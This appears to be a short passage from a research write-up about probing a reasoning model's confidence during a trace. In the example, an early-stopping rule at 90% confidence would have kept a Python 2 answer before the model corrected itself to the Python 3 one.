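In one trace, R1 worked out what a line of code prints in Python 3. After R1 went through the options, the probe gave about 90% confidence to the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ and corrected itself. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.
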